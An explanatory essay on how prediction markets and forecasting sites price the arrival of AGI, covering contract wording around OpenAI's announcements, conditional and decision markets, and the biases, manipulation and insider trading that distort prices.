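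Kalshi and Polymarket mostly avoid these difficulties by settling bets on whether a company announces AGI. On Polymarket, "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027" pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. The rules, as Struct reproduces them, make official information from OpenAI the primary source but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting".

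Kalshi's rules for its own contract on an OpenAI announcement are shorter. Solflare lists only "Outcome verified from OpenAI" for checking the claim, and doesn't mention representatives or news reports. An offhand claim by a senior employee could therefore settle one contract and not the other, even though the two look interchangeable.

Both contracts depend on whether OpenAI announces AGI, regardless of what it has built. They would pay if the company made the announcement to sell a product, even if every outside expert disagreed. If OpenAI built a system that most people would call AGI but avoided the word for legal or political reasons, the contracts would expire worthless. An announcement by Anthropic or Google would not count.

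Traders pay attention to how contracts are worded. On 2 September 2026, Kalshi had two contracts on the launch of OpenAI's next model. The one on whether OpenAI would release "Astra" before October traded at 98 to 99 cents. The other, which required the release of "a model called GPT-6 or greater", traded at 87 to 89 cents (Hari 2026, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*). Traders were almost sure of the launch but put about a 10% chance on OpenAI choosing another name. OpenAI released the model the next day as GPT-6 Astra.

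OpenAI's incentives to declare AGI also changed during 2026. Until April, reaching AGI would have ended the share of revenue that it pays to Microsoft. On 27 April the two companies amended the agreement so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress, according to TechTrenches. This removed a financial motive to declare AGI, but it also made a declaration less likely to start a dispute with Microsoft, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The wording of the exchange contracts stayed the same, even though OpenAI now had different reasons for making or withholding the declaration they describe.

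One of the events in the Manifold market on the Hendrycks definition is an OpenAI announcement "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft". Since the amendment, that event may no longer be possible.

### March 2026: Jensen Huang's remark

On 22 March, the podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Fridman defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked how far away it was. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Huang had in mind something like an app that is briefly popular and then dies away, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

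Huang doesn't work for OpenAI, so nothing he says can settle either contract. His remark could have changed the price only by persuading traders that OpenAI would soon make the claim itself, and any such effect was small or didn't last. In late 2025, the odds of an OpenAI announcement in the coming year were 11 to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*. Kalshi's price was 15% on 3 April, twelve days after the interview came out. Polymarket's was 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

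A steady price still implies some change of view, because the deadline gets closer. A 15% chance spread evenly over twelve months is about 1.3% a month, while a 12% chance spread evenly over the last seven months is about 1.8% a month.

### September 2026: "Welcome to the AGI era"

Statements by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were a much better test of the wording. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. On 3 September he ended the briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left it to others to judge whether Astra qualified, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

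The No side seems right under Polymarket's rules, which require an announcement that OpenAI has created AGI. Brockman gave a personal opinion and invited people to disagree with it, and the company's official account launched the model without using the term. Yes holders still have a reasonable argument, because Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is surely an official representative, and he said at an official launch that AGI was here. Polymarket's decision would have been much harder if he had left out "for me personally". The case for Yes is weaker under Kalshi's wording.

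Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless. His post also promoted Nvidia's chips. Neither the post nor his podcast remark counts under the contracts. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still treated an OpenAI announcement before 2027 as an open question for crypto bettors, so the launch had not settled the matter by then.

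OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". TechTrenches complains that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations and its closest measure of such performance. This is a fair criticism of the claim, but it doesn't affect the contracts, because OpenAI could have triggered the payment by announcing AGI even if it had published a terrible GDPval score.

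### Who decides a dispute

Kalshi settles its own contracts. A trader who thinks it has misread the rules can complain to the CFTC, its regulator. At least one did in February 2026, after the rapper Cardi B appeared in the Super Bowl halftime show and Kalshi had to decide whether her appearance counted as performing. Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket users were angry about the result of a similar contract. People disagreed about what had happened even though millions had watched it live. The word "announces" in an AGI contract could easily cause the same kind of dispute as "performs" did here.

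Polymarket lets outsiders decide how its markets settle, using the "optimistic oracle" of UMA, a cryptocurrency project. An approved participant proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set time, it stands. If someone does and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's currency vote on the answer.

Someone with a large bet could buy enough of the currency to vote through a false result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes two defences. First, honest voters can profit at the attackers' expense, as long as everyone expects everyone else to vote honestly. Second, the currency loses value if people stop trusting the oracle, so its owners have a reason to get the answer right even if they have other interests at stake. According to the blog, the system works most of the time but is prone to "oracle drama", as with a question about whether Volodymyr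 Zelensky would wear a suit.

These incentives work best when there is a plain fact to report. If OpenAI's president makes an ambiguous statement about having reached AGI, a voter who wants to be on the winning side has to guess how the other voters will interpret it. Polymarket's rules add to the problem because they give two sources and no way to resolve a conflict between them. If the official account stays silent while most newspapers report that OpenAI has declared AGI, the word "primary" suggests that the company's silence should count for more. But the newspaper reports would still be relevant, and traders could argue for weeks about how much weight to give them.

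The amounts at stake on AGI have been small so far. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 of Polymarket's 2026 contract, which had about $9,000 in open offers. Trading in the 2025 contract reached $358,000, and its Yes shares finished at about a tenth of a cent. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters likewise gave only a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim AGI before the end of the year.

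The latest available figures for each venue are from different months, and all except those from Metaculus predate the release of Astra. The percentages are the chance that the event happens, and the dates are medians except on Manifold, where the date is an average.

| Venue | Wording | Date of figure | Value | Volume or participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, via Solflare | OpenAI announces it has attained AGI before 2027 | 3 April 2026 | 15% | Not listed |
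| Kalshi, via Solflare | The same, before 2028 | 3 April 2026 | 26% | Not listed |
| Kalshi, via Solflare | The same, before 2030 | 3 April 2026 | 44% | Not listed |
| Polymarket, via ClearMarket | OpenAI or an official representative announces it has created AGI by 31 December 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 12% | $78,000, 504 traders |
| Polymarket, via Struct | The same, by 31 December 2025 | End of 2025 | About 0.1% | $358,000, 1,000 traders |
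| Metaculus | First weakly general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced | 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus | First general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced | 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Manifold | Copy of Metaculus' "first general AI system" question | 18 April 2026 | May 2036 | 23 traders |
| Manifold | Metaculus' "first general AI system" question is too weak | 19 April 2026 | 76% | 7 traders |

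## Conditional bets and conditional forecasts

The date of AGI depends partly on uncertain events, such as a treaty to limit AI. A forecaster might expect AGI by 2030 if governments don't restrict AI companies, and much later if they do. A single price averages over both possibilities. A conditional bet covers only one of them, because both sides get their stakes back if the stated event doesn't happen.

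### The called-off bet

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used conditional bets to define conditional probability. A buyer pays q dollars for a contract that pays $1 if a condition B is met and an event A happens. If B is not met, the seller refunds the q dollars.

Let A be "AGI arrives by the end of 2030" and B be "the US limits the size of AI training runs before 2028". Here are invented probabilities for one trader.

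| | AGI by the end of 2030 | No AGI by then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| No limit | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Total | 34% | 66% | 100% |

She gains 1 − q if there is a limit and AGI arrives, loses q if there is a limit and AGI doesn't arrive, and breaks even if there is no limit. Her expected gain is P(A and B)(1 − q) − P(B and not A)q, which simplifies to P(A and B) − qP(B). It is zero when

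q = P(A and B) / P(B).

This ratio is the probability of A given B, written P(A|B). Here it is 2/20, so the fair price is 10 cents. The opposite contract, which is refunded if there is a limit, is worth 32/80, or 40 cents. An ordinary contract on AGI by 2030 is worth 34 cents, the average of these two prices weighted by the chances of a limit and no limit.

The buyer of a conditional contract doesn't need a view on whether the condition will be met (Marginal Revolution, *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, 2026). Suppose this trader raised her estimate of the chance of a limit from 20% to 40%, but still thought AGI had a 10% chance with a limit and a 40% chance without one. The ordinary contract's value to her would fall to 28 cents, while the conditional contracts would still be worth 10 and 40 cents.

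Robin Hanson gets the same price without refunds. His slides, *Conditional Markets*, use contracts on whether the US moves troops and whether war follows. To apply his method to AGI, a trader could swap a tenth of a contract that pays $1 if there is a limit for one whole contract that pays $1 if there is a limit and AGI arrives. Without a limit, both contracts are worthless and neither side gains anything. The rate at which people are willing to swap them is the conditional probability of AGI given a limit.

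Traders have little reason to correct a bad price when the condition is unlikely to be met. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2035 costs 10 cents, refunded if there is no such treaty, and a trader is convinced it is worth 30. She expects to make 20 cents if there is a treaty, but there is a 95% chance of a refund, so her expected profit is 1 cent. She would earn more, about 1.2 cents, by keeping her 10 cents in a savings account at 4% interest for three years. The Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* raises the same problem for markets about which presidential candidate is more likely to start a war.

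### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. Each pair links an existing yes-or-no question, the "parent", to another question, the "child". Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming that the parent resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't happen, and it later scores the other branch like an ordinary forecast on the child question.

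In an example from Metaculus (2023), forecasters gave Alphabet's market value a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value dropped below $1 trillion anyway, only the 44% forecast would count. A conditional pair like this can show that two people disagree about how two events are connected, even if they agree on the chance of each event separately.

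Annulment doesn't give forecasters a reason to misreport. If the parent question has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, every answer on the if-Yes branch has a fifth of the expected score it would have without annulment, so a forecaster's honest answer still has the highest expected score.

One pair of conditional forecasts covered the date of AGI if three AI labs did, or did not, constrain capabilities before 2026. The condition, given in full in Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), was a joint statement committing the labs to constrain their AI's capabilities. Manifold's copy of the question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, lists the frontier labs as of April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Slowing down without a statement wouldn't meet the condition, but signing one apparently would, even if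 the labs then carried on as before.

The parent question, whether the labs would issue the statement, resolved No. The median date for AGI, from just 15 forecasters, had been 16 May 2030 if the labs issued the statement and 15 April 2028 if they didn't. Metaculus annulled the first forecast, so no one can ever check its accuracy. The second remains open until the AGI question resolves.

The 25-month gap suggests that this small group associated a joint statement with later AGI. It doesn't show that a statement would have delayed AGI by 25 months, or even that the group thought it would. Once a statement became unlikely, forecasters also had little reason to think hard about the forecast that assumed one, because it probably wouldn't count. In November 2025, the community put the chance of a statement at 0.5%.

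The dates look even less reliable than the gap. Once the parent had resolved No, the second branch was equivalent to the child question on its own. From its title, the child appears to be the harder of Metaculus' two main AGI questions, which had a median of February 2033 in June 2026. The 15 forecasters' median was almost five years earlier. They may have been unusually optimistic about AI progress, or they may have stopped updating their forecasts. The difference between the two groups was more than twice the difference between the two branches.

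### Questions about the world after AGI

Other questions make the arrival of AGI the condition. These were the Metaculus forecasts in October 2026 for the world five years after AGI.

| Five years after AGI | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the US population in employment | 39.7% | 17.7–55.6% | 28 |
| Average annual growth in world real GDP | 7.4% | 3.4–11.6% | 35 |
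| Biological human population | 8.79 billion | 8.4–9.28 billion | 41 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.5% | 3.2–8.3% | 35 |
| Chance that human mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | | 85 |
| Chance that humans are extinct | 1% | | 168 |

The forecasters don't have to predict when AGI will arrive. This makes the questions easier to answer, but the arrival date may affect the answers. AGI in 2028 might be more dangerous than AGI in 2045 because people would have had less time to prepare, and the 1% figure covers both cases.

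In July 2024, will_aldred (2024) opened the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036. The median forecast for AGI was November 2030, so there is roughly an even chance that the five years won't be over by the resolution date. Presumably Metaculus would extend the question.

The median also hides a lot of disagreement. In October 2024, when 70 people had answered, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. If the mean gave everyone equal weight, the more worried half must have averaged about 26%.

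A more basic problem with the 1% is that nobody would be around to be scored if the answer were Yes. If humanity survives, a forecaster who believes extinction has a 30% chance gets 49 points for saying 30% under Metaculus's logarithmic score, and 99 points for saying 1%. If humanity dies out, the penalty for saying 1% is hundreds of points, but she won't be alive to receive it. She therefore does best by giving the lowest number the site allows, however likely she thinks extinction is. Many forecasters probably answer honestly even though the scoring gives them no reason to.

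The other questions in the table have a milder version of this problem. Metaculus can score forecasts of employment only if people survive, so those forecasts are effectively conditional on survival as well as on AGI. The most extreme example is Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), where 66 forecasters gave a median of March 2046 for the death of the last human. Nobody would be left to score these forecasts if the catastrophe happened, and there would be no date to score them against if it didn't.

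### Why a condition is not a cause

Labs may be more willing to promise restraint when progress is already slow, since they would give up less. A joint statement would then be a sign that AGI will arrive later, even if it had no effect on anyone's research.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The labs have a 10% chance of issuing a statement if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow, and they ignore any statement they issue.

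The chance of a statement is 25%, made up of 5% from the fast case and 20% from the slow case. The chance of a statement followed by AGI is 0.05 × 60% + 0.20 × 20%, or 7%. The fair price of a contract on AGI that counts only if there is a statement is therefore 7/25, or 28 cents. The same calculation gives 44 cents if the contract counts only when there is no statement. In this example a statement has no effect on the chance of AGI, but a reader could easily conclude from the two prices that it cuts that chance by 16 points.

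The error can also go the other way. If the labs slowed down because a new model had frightened them, the slowdown would be a sign that AGI was close. The conditional median might then be earlier with a slowdown than without one, even though the slowdown delayed AGI.

Statisticians distinguish P(A|B), the probability of A after learning that B has happened, from P(A|do(B)), the probability of A after someone deliberately brings B about. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly, if at all.

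### The dispute over decision markets

Hanson wants organisations to use conditional markets to make decisions. A company's board could open two markets on the company's future share price, one that counts only if it fires the chief executive and one that counts only if it doesn't, and choose the option with the higher price. When governments use such markets to make decisions, he calls it "futarchy". A government considering a limit on training runs could compare the price of a bet on AGI by 2030 if it imposes the limit with the price if it doesn't.

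In July 2026, a scandal raised the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary in Maine from 9% to 96%. The Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution divides the 9-point gain by the 87-point rise and estimates that replacing him raised the party's chance by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal didn't separately affect the party's chance. Conditional markets would have shown the Democrats' chances with and without Platner before the scandal, with no need for this calculation.

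Dynomight objects that the two prices would still be conditional probabilities. If Tesla's chair fired Elon Musk, traders might suspect that she hated him enough to damage the company, so the price conditional on his firing could be low even if a new chief executive would do a better job. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the general point in 2015.

Promising to follow the market doesn't necessarily help. In Dynomight's example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. People trade contracts on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice based on what is known at the start, but suppose traders learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands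 heads, its price rises and buyers win. If it always lands tails, its price falls and they get their money back. A bet on coin B therefore has a 59% chance of standing and wins whenever it stands, so its fair price is a full dollar.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market, and coin B rose to about 90%. The Manifold newsletter compares the example to gerrymandering and describes both as abuses that careful design can prevent. It says that real decisions rarely involve exactly known odds or a scheduled revelation.

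Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the early price was misleading, but says the bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone decides. He proposes letting the decision-makers trade and announcing the timing of the decision just beforehand, so that nothing new comes out in between. The closing prices in Bailey's market were correct because everyone knew by then what coin B was.

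Dynomight's answer was a market that closes at an unpredictable time. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that it closes and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B, so half the time the revelation comes first. Bets on coin B are called off only if the revelation comes first and the coin always lands tails, which has a 20.5% chance (0.5 × 41%). The fair price before any revelation is therefore about 74 cents (0.59/0.795), and it can stay there until the market closes. Hanson would split this into a series of markets, one before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

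Hanson's solution seems workable for a board that can choose when to decide, but it would be much harder to apply to a slowdown in AI. A lab would probably decide after seeing test results for its unreleased models that outside traders can't see, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. Forecasts on Metaculus are even further from his design, since nobody has promised to act on them.

Conditional markets can also reward dishonest forecasts when they are used to make decisions. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast of finishing on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. She can earn a reward for correcting A's figure, but only if the manager hires A. She therefore has a reason to push B's figure below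 70%, so that the manager hires the worse developer and she collects the reward.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward each honest forecast only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including those that look bad. They propose choosing at random, with the better options more likely, and dividing the reward by the probability of the option chosen. If the manager hires the lower-rated developer 1% of the time, the reward for forecasts about that developer is 100 times as large. The expert's expected reward for each forecast then doesn't depend on how it affects the decision. But the manager must sometimes make the worse choice and could owe a very large sum when that happens.

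Randomising the decision also solves the problem of causation. If a coin flip decided whether the labs issued their statement, the statement would no longer be a sign of slow progress. In the earlier example, both contracts would be worth 40 cents, which correctly shows that the statement has no effect.

Hanson has proposed versions that leave fewer decisions to chance. In one, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, decides by flipping a coin. This happens once in 36 rolls on average. Traders bet on what will happen after those coin flips, and the decision-maker can use their prices to make the other decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved. He admits that this gives good estimates only of what happens without the change. A commenter questions whether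 even those estimates are good unless bets count only when the rejection was random, and this concern seems right.

A lab might agree to decide at random whether to delay a minor release by a month, but a government is unlikely to choose that way whether to sign a treaty on AGI. For the largest decisions about AI, conditional prices will therefore continue to reflect both the effects of the decision and other factors correlated with it.

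### Cancellation clauses in private bets

Private bettors often make conditional bets without calling them that. Hanson and Fox bet on which kind of AGI will dominate, and neither wins unless one kind does. A reader was willing to take the 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on AI milestones, but asked to cancel it if the major labs deliberately slowed down, alone or together. The reader didn't expect a slowdown but didn't want to bet money against one.

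Such a clause can change who should accept the odds. At 3:1, the reader needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Suppose the labs have a 20% chance of slowing down, and the chance of AI reaching two milestones is 40% if they do and 80% if they don't. Without the clause, the reader wins 72% of the time and should refuse. With it, the reader wins 80% of the bets that stand and should accept. Barnett's side would want the bet only without the clause, since the clause cancels the cases in which they were most likely to win. The reader's acceptance therefore implies at least a 75% chance of two milestones by 2030 only on the condition that the labs don't slow down.

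The parties would also need to agree on what counts as a slowdown. A lab might delay a model because of safety concerns, a shortage of chips or a disappointing test, and a bettor about to lose would have a reason to call any such delay deliberate. A signed joint statement, like the one in the Metaculus pair, would be much easier to check, but labs could slow down without one.

A clause that looks neutral can still favour one side. Grilo, for example, promised to cancel his even-odds bet on superintelligence if Metaculus changed its criteria. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by the deadline, and Metaculus would rewrite the question in half of those cases, because AI was about to meet a badly worded test, and never otherwise. The believer then wins 30% of the time, loses 40% and gets a refund the other 30%. She would be right to refuse the bet, even though she thinks superintelligence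 will probably arrive in time.

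## What pushes prices and forecasts away from the true probability

Even an unconditional contract with clear wording can trade for months at a price that well-informed people think is wrong. Several causes make an early arrival of strong AI look more likely than it is. Others make it look less likely or have no consistent direction. The errors range from a fraction of a percentage point to perhaps ten points.

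### Locked-up capital

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 3% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI within a year, and Yes costs 5 cents. She can bet against an announcement by buying No at 95 cents. On average she will get back 97 cents, a return of about 2%. A savings account at 4% would pay her nearly twice as much without risk, so she leaves the price where it is.

The discounting formula gives the range of prices at which she would not trade. She would buy No only if Yes cost more than 6.7 cents, and Yes only if it cost less than 2.9 cents. With a deadline four years away, those limits become 17 cents and 2.6 cents. The price can be too high by much more than it can be too low before she trades, because betting against an unlikely event requires putting up nearly all the money. For an event that is almost certain, the buyer of Yes ties up more money, so the price can stay too low.

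Locked-up capital keeps an unlikely event overpriced only if somebody wants to buy Yes at 15 cents, for fun or out of conviction. Other traders then have too little reason to bring the price back down. A trader who bets on No can sell her contracts at a profit before the deadline if Yes falls to 8 cents next month. But the price will fall only if other people also bet against the error, and they have the same weak incentive.

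Exchanges have tried to fix this by paying interest. In 2024 Kalshi began paying it on open positions as well as on cash, and Polymarket later began paying 4% a year for holding positions in some long-dated markets. If the exchange pays 3% and a savings account pays 4%, waiting costs the trader only 1% a year. She would then buy No on the four-year contract once Yes cost more than about 7 cents, instead of 17. This helps only on contracts that earn the interest, and only while the rate keeps up with what savers can get elsewhere.

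Polymarket also lets traders reuse collateral when only one of several outcomes can happen. Someone who creates and sells a Yes contract on each of three candidates in an election needs one dollar of collateral instead of three, because only one candidate can win. This rule would cover a market on the year AGI is announced, but it doesn't cover a series of contracts on whether AGI will be announced by successive deadlines, because an announcement in 2027 would make every later deadline pay out too.

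The evidence that shared collateral helps is poor. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that Polymarket buyers who paid under 10 cents lost 26% of their money in events with shared collateral and 10% in events without it. The theory predicts smaller losses with shared collateral. The two groups contained different events, so sharing collateral may still have reduced losses. But the comparison suggests that locked-up capital isn't the main reason people overpay for unlikely outcomes.

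### The favourite–longshot bias

Bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes, so they lose more per dollar on outsiders than on favourites. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias and have been measuring it at racetracks since the 1940s.

Kalshi has the same pattern. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied almost 314,000 daily prices for about 46,000 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using at most the last ten days of trading for each contract. People who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Locked-up capital can't explain losses this large, because ten days' interest at 4% a year is about 0.1%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. They also found some evidence that the bias was shrinking.

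Part of the 60% may come from Kalshi's whole-cent prices. Everyone in the sample traded at whole cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance cost at least one cent, and a buyer who paid one cent would lose 90% on average.

On Polymarket, the average return on contracts bought for under 10 cents depends on how one weights them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers lost 19% of the total money they spent on these contracts, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The average is a 6% loss if every contract counts equally, and a 4% gain if every event counts equally, with all its contracts grouped together, such as those on the candidates in an election. Returns were worse for events with many contracts and for those on which people spent the most. In technology markets, which presumably include those on AI,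 the loss was about 20% whether weighted by money spent or equally by contract, but only the equal-weighted figure is clearly different from zero.

These percentages make the prices sound less accurate than they are. A 20% loss on 5-cent contracts means the event happened 4% of the time instead of 5%. Across all Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, the average price was about a quarter of a percentage point too high. That error matters a lot to someone buying the contracts but makes very little difference to the forecast.

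The errors are larger for distant deadlines. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated how much correction prices needed to match outcomes. The method converts a price p into odds, p/(1 − p), and raises them to a power b. A b of 1 means prices needed no correction, and a b above 1 means they were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed but 1.32 more than a month before closing. For political contracts at that distance, it was 1.73.

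This table applies both numbers to Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement on 3 April 2026. For example, a probability of 15% is odds of 0.176. Raising those odds to the power 1.32 gives 0.101, which is a probability of about 9%.

| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi price | Corrected with b = 1.32 | Corrected with b = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 20% | 14% |
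| Before 2030 | 44% | 42% | 40% |

The corrections are rough, partly because they leave out a second term in Le's model, which allows for a general tilt towards Yes or No. None of Le's six categories was AI, and in entertainment b was slightly below 1 even at the longest distance. The data also cover only contracts that had settled by the end of 2025, and none of those had a 2030 deadline. Still, an error of 6 to 10 points on the 2027 contract is plausible, which would make the price roughly two or three times too high.

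This kind of correction barely changes prices near 50%, but another bias affects those prices too. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades. In contracts about a single company or person, traders overpaid for Yes at every price, not only at low ones. The traders who had posted the offers they accepted earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract, compared with 0.82 cents in contracts on things like inflation or share indices. The contract on an OpenAI announcement is about a single company, so its 44-cent price may well be a few cents too high.

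Removing the most habitual longshot buyers wouldn't solve the problem. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of Polymarket accounts most prone to buying longshots spent 27% of the money that went into cheap contracts the next month, but lost about as much per dollar as everyone else.

### Thin trading and manipulation

A displayed price can move without anyone changing their mind. In May 2025, Kalshi's site showed a 28% chance of a certain US inflation figure because the last trade was at 28 cents. In the order book that Bürgi and colleagues reproduce, the cheapest Yes contract on offer cost 32 cents. Anyone could have raised the displayed chance to 32% by buying one contract, for about 34 cents including the fee.

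Moving the offers takes more money. Buying everything for sale at 32 and 33 cents would have cost about $3,400. Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement in 2026 had only about $9,000 in open offers in June, so a few thousand dollars would probably have moved its price a long way.

Evidence from US elections suggests that prices are easier to beat in thinly traded markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether trading on the forecasts of statistical election models would have been profitable on Kalshi. None of the models would have made money on the presidential contracts, which drew more than $200 million. One clearly would have on contracts for 24 House districts, which together drew less than $424,000 and were only six days old. Polymarket's AGI contracts are closer in size to the House contracts than to the presidential ones.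 They have been open for longer, which should make their prices more accurate, but there are no opinion polls on AGI that could be used to build a rival model.

More volume doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. The Asterisk article examined 5,703 settled markets judged useful, and higher volume went with greater accuracy only in those that lasted at least 90 days. The article suggests that popular short-lived markets may attract less informed traders, or that a few people account for most of the money. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on longshots were 29% in the contracts with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the others. Some of the volume may also be fake. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded 18% of accounts, with 4% of the spending, because they traded mostly with a few partners, which may mean that people were trading with themselves.

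Several groups could gain from a misleading AGI price. A high price might help an AI company attract investors or help a campaigner argue that governments must act now, while a low one would suit a lobbyist who wants governments to wait. Journalists increasingly quote these markets, and a quoted price could be worth far more to such people than the few thousand dollars they would lose on the bet.

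A manipulator can distort the price of a distant contract for longer and at lower cost than that of a near one. The usual defence against manipulation is that other traders profit by betting against the manipulator, but they profit less when the deadline is far away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within a month, and someone holds its price at 30 cents when informed traders think the chance is 15%. Those traders can buy No for 70 cents and expect to get back 85 cents on average within a few weeks, so they will quickly push the price down. If the deadline is four years away and the exchange pays no interest, that 85 cents is worth only about 73 cents today. The traders' expected gain is then 3 cents for every 70 cents they tie up, with a 15% chance of losing the whole stake, and many would not bother.

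Bettors can also try to manipulate the settlement. In March 2025, holders of Yes on a US–Ukraine mineral deal waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then flooded its voting system with demands to settle the contract as Yes. They argued that an apparent agreement in February should count, even though it had since fallen apart. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the only case in which the system broke down, rather than producing a result that people could reasonably dispute. A similar group could use an ambiguous statement about AGI to push for settlement in its favor.

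### Inside knowledge

Employees of AI companies often know about an announcement before traders do, and some have apparently traded on that knowledge. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a WIRED report summarised by Gizmodo. The company's policy forbids staff to use such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

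Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the most striking case, 13 new accounts staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Another new account made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. The timing doesn't prove that these people had inside information, and some may have been guessing or following rumours.

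In May 2026 prosecutors went further and charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches to make over $1.2 million on Polymarket (Fortune, 2026). The CFTC also sued him. Google put him on leave and said he had found the data with a tool available to all employees, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). If that is right, an insider need not be senior. Many people would probably also see a draft press release about AGI.

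Regulators and exchanges began to act at about the same time. The CFTC issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets in February 2026. That month Kalshi announced that it had fined an editor of MrBeast's YouTube videos $20,000 and suspended him for two years. He had traded about $4,000 on markets about the videos with "near-perfect" success, and his employer later fired him (Fortune, 2026). In October, Kalshi was looking into a handful of small bets that had correctly picked Trump's next press secretary, according to KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

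Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of about $143 million in anomalous profits across several prediction markets. The figure comes from screening for suspicious patterns, so it probably includes some profits made by people who were only lucky or well informed.

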